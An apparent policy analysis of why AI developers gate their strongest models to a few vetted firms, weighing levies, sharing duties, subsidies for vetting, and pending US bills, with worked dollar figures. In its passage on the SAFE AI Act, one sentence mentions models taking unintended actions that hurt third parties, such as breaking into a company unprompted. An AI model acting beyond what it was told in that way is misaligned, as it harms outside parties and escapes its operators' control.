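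An unreleased model can be very valuable to its developer. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were behind some of the worst recent safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

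Some of the people involved see a middle course, in which developers keep their strongest models in-house and outsiders benefit from them through finished products. The competitive advantage would then shift to the developer. If Anthropic kept its best flaw-finding model and sold only the scans, CrowdStrike and Sophos would both be competing against a supplier with a tool that neither could buy. A levy on admitted firms would raise nothing because no firms would be admitted, and a waiting period before general release would never begin if it depended on the first outside firm getting access. The period could instead begin when the developer first uses the model in a product it sells.

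### Why developers have actually restricted models

The fees in the example are much larger than anything Anthropic is known to have collected. When Glasswing launched, Anthropic offered members usage credits, and by June it charged the same for the gated model as for the public one. If *F* is close to zero, a levy or a sharing duty can't reduce it much. Anthropic must have had other reasons to gate Mythos, and several are plausible.

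One motive for restricting access is fear of the harm, which is the reason Anthropic gave. It could have sold the best model in the world to anybody but chose not to for two months. That is fairly good evidence that it thought *H* was high, but not conclusive, because it may not have been able to serve many more customers.

Leicht stresses that each extra user of a top AI model needs a lot of computing power, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for space in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Besanson recounts that developers complained in the spring that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some guessed that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson points out that ordinary capacity problems could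 produce the same complaints.

A developer without spare chips loses little by gating, because new customers would only displace existing ones. If *S* in the example were $15 million instead of $40 million, general release would lose $10 million, and the developer would still clearly prefer gating under the gross levy. But this changes when the new data centres open. The developer might then end a gate because it has spare capacity to sell, whether or not the danger has passed.

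Another possible motive is to stop rivals from copying the model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, which requires extensive access to the better model. Leicht argues that a company can hardly earn back its research costs if a competitor can copy the result within six months, and expects developers to tighten access for that reason. In July, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to help AI companies share information about such copying by foreign adversaries. Because developers may restrict access to prevent copying, *H* can include a purely commercial loss, and a developer's willingness to restrict a model is an unreliable sign that the model is dangerous. However, none of this shows that copying was the reason for Glasswing.

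A fixed date for general release would threaten a developer that restricts access to prevent copying, since copyists could then use the model too. Admitting more vetted firms would bother the developer less, because it can monitor how they use the model.

Reputation is harder to judge. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic as having always presented itself as the company that will take costly steps for safety. Withholding a model fits that image and also advertises the model's power to investors and customers. Leicht mentions the suspicion that Glasswing was "doomer" marketing, and thinks OpenAI's decision to limit its own cyber model made this less believable, though OpenAI may have wanted the same publicity. Anthropic gets any reputational benefit from the public, so a tax on CrowdStrike wouldn't reduce it.

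Approved customers can also repay developers indirectly. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the lists for the most powerful models had often included major enterprise customers. A bank or software company that gets a scarce place on a list might buy more of the developer's ordinary products out of gratitude, or in the hope of getting another place. That income belongs in *F*, and the June prices don't rule it out.

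OpenAI clearly didn't restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol for profit. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing the limited preview as "bad news". OpenAI had planned to open the model to everybody and changed course because the government asked. It told customers that the preview was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. A company in that position gives up sales now to avoid losing more later. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had lost all its sales of Fable 5 because of a government order.

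| Motive for gating | Remedy most likely to weaken it |
|---|---|
| Fees from admitted firms | Levy on the gross gain, or a broad sharing duty |
| Fear of harm | None directly, but a fixed date can force the release |
| Shortage of computing power | None, though a fixed date may be impossible to meet |
| Fear of copying | Fixed date |
| Reputation for caution | None |
| Pressure from the government | None |

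### Could developers restrict too much?

If excluding others is profitable, a developer may restrict access to models that it ought to release. In those cases, a remedy that weakens the incentive to restrict access does good.

The fees cause the problem. Admitted firms pay them out of profit taken from the excluded firms, so society gains nothing from *F*. In the example, gating costs society $140 million: $96 million in savings that eight firms miss ($2 million a month each for six months), $40 million in the developer's lost sales and $4 million spent on vetting. A gate that prevents all the harm from general release is worthwhile only if that harm is greater than $140 million.

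The total harm depends on what share of it the developer's *H* of $25 million represents. If the developer would bear a quarter of the harm, the total is $100 million, and releasing the model would leave society $40 million better off. In that case, the gross levy corrects a mistake. If the developer would bear only a tenth, the total is $250 million, and the release that the levy brings about leaves society $110 million worse off. The developer makes the same choices in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from its behaviour which case applies.

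Admitting all ten firms is better than either alternative in both cases. The excluded firms gain their $96 million in savings and the developer gains $40 million in sales, while vetting costs rise by $16 million. Compared with restricting access to two firms, society gains $120 million, minus the cost of the added leak risk.

A developer that sells its own products has a further reason to restrict too much. In Besanson's basic model, the more such a developer earns from supplying other companies, the less incentive it has to hinder them. A levy that lowers the developer's fees therefore has the unwelcome side effect of strengthening that incentive.

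Besanson also argues that perfectly equal treatment isn't the best rule, because developers invest more when they can keep some of the benefit. The argument is about speed and quality of service, not safety-based access restrictions, and Besanson assumes how strongly investment responds rather than proving it. Still, it is a reason not to try to eliminate the windfall entirely.

Governments could also reduce gating without making developers less cautious. Leicht wants them to make the world harder to attack, so that fewer models are dangerous enough to restrict. For biology, that could mean checking who orders genetic material. If release really would do less harm as a result, a developer is right to release its model sooner.

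### When the law requires the gate

A developer that is legally barred from releasing a model can't respond to a levy by releasing it. It can only gate the model or keep it in-house. In the example, after the gross levy, gating is worth $8 million to the developer and keeping the model in-house is worth $10 million, so the developer withdraws the model even when *H* is only $25 million. The ban removes the danger that a remedy will cause an unsafe release, but makes it more likely that defenders will lose access.

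*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would let the US government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main rule | Effect on the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | General release isn't available until approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test models before internal or external use | In-house use is no longer free of checks |
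| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Licensed private bodies assess developers, with no binding federal safety standards | Smallest change unless the government blocks the model |

The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe cover whether a developer may release or use a model, not whether Sophos gets it on the same day as CrowdStrike. Congress could quite easily add a rule on equal access, since a regulator that tells a developer to limit a model to approved users could also require the developer to invite those users' direct competitors. The regulator could also make the developer offer the model to important defenders, so that the developer can't escape a levy by withdrawing the model.

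Some of the provisions would raise *H*. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that hurt third parties, such as breaking into a company without being told to. It may not cover a thief who deliberately uses the model to rob a bank, which is the danger a gate is meant to prevent. A general duty of care might cover more. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose one, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws, so developers would still face whatever liability the states impose.

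In-house use would also get more attention. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the July version of the act, since revised, required large developers to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. Penalties ran up to $1 million per violation per day. A six-month violation could cost about $180 million, far more than the developer could make from the model in the example. Developers would then have less reason to think that keeping a model in-house would avoid attention.

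None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The administration's framework is still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which models the framework covers. An excluded firm therefore can't tell whether a developer chose to restrict a model or had to, and doesn't know whom to complain to.

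Developers would like to keep the decision about whether to restrict access. Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Hashim argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If the law leaves the choice to developers, each remedy's effect on their incentives matters much more.

Officials can restrict too much for their own reasons. Leicht speculates that the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers for the US government, might want a new model early to exploit the software flaws it finds before anyone repairs them. A government could also offer or refuse access to gain leverage in trade talks. Neither motive concerns keeping the model from criminals, and a levy on admitted firms would not change either one.

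Requiring developers to restrict access also shifts lobbying from the developers to the government. Leicht expects a few large start-ups to get access because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists. A 50% levy on the windfall would halve the most that the ten firms might spend competing for places, from $48 million to $24 million. Published criteria would probably reduce this spending more.

### Would firms still want to join?

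Restricted access does little for defence if the firms it is meant for don't join. In the example, they have strong reasons to join even after a levy. An admitted firm keeps $12 million of its gain from other firms' exclusion and saves another $12 million by using the model. A firm left outside loses $9 million to its admitted rivals, and the levy doesn't remove that loss, so joining is worth up to $33 million.

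Organizations without competitors are more likely to be put off accepting access. A public hospital gains no customers from having Mythos, so it would owe nothing under a levy on the true windfall, but the paperwork needed to prove this might discourage it. A broad duty to share results could also put off larger firms. If CrowdStrike had to report every flaw in its own products and expected lawsuits to follow, the cost could exceed the $33 million, and it would be safer with a weaker model and no duty. A duty limited to shared software carries much less of that risk.

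### Paying developers while taxing users

A government that wants both a levy and a gate could tax the admitted firms and use some of the money to pay the developer. Under the gross levy, the developer needs a little over $7 million to prefer gating to general release. The levy raises $36 million from the two firms if the gate stays in place, so a payment of $8 million would leave $28 million for helping the excluded firms. The levy with deductible fees raises $24 million and needs no payment to the developer, so combining the gross levy with a payment would leave only $4 million more.

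That small gain depends on the government knowing the developer's costs and fears, which it doesn't. Developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate the sales they are giving up, and many would have restricted access anyway and would just keep the money. Giving drug companies six months of extra exclusivity for testing drugs in children had a similar flaw, because the size of the reward had little to do with what the tests cost.

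Payment could also lead developers to gate models unnecessarily. Suppose a less dangerous model has an *H* of only $10 million. General release yields $30 million and gating yields $20 million, so the developer would release it. A standard payment of $12 million for every gated model would raise the yield from gating to $32 million, so the developer would restrict a model it considered fit to sell and would have a financial reason to judge its next model dangerous.

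Paying for the vetting is a better idea. If the government reimburses the $2 million it costs to check each firm, admitting only two firms yields the developer $24 million. Admitting all ten yields the full $40 million in sales, provided the other eight account for all the sales lost by restricting access. The developer would therefore choose to admit all ten. The government spends $20 million and collects no levy, because there is no windfall to tax, but the eight firms save $96 million.

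If the developer were paid only for approvals, it might approve firms carelessly. The government should therefore pay for each completed check, whether the applicant passes or fails, and have an independent auditor review a sample. Auditors who could do this may soon be in place. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who could also check the refusals.
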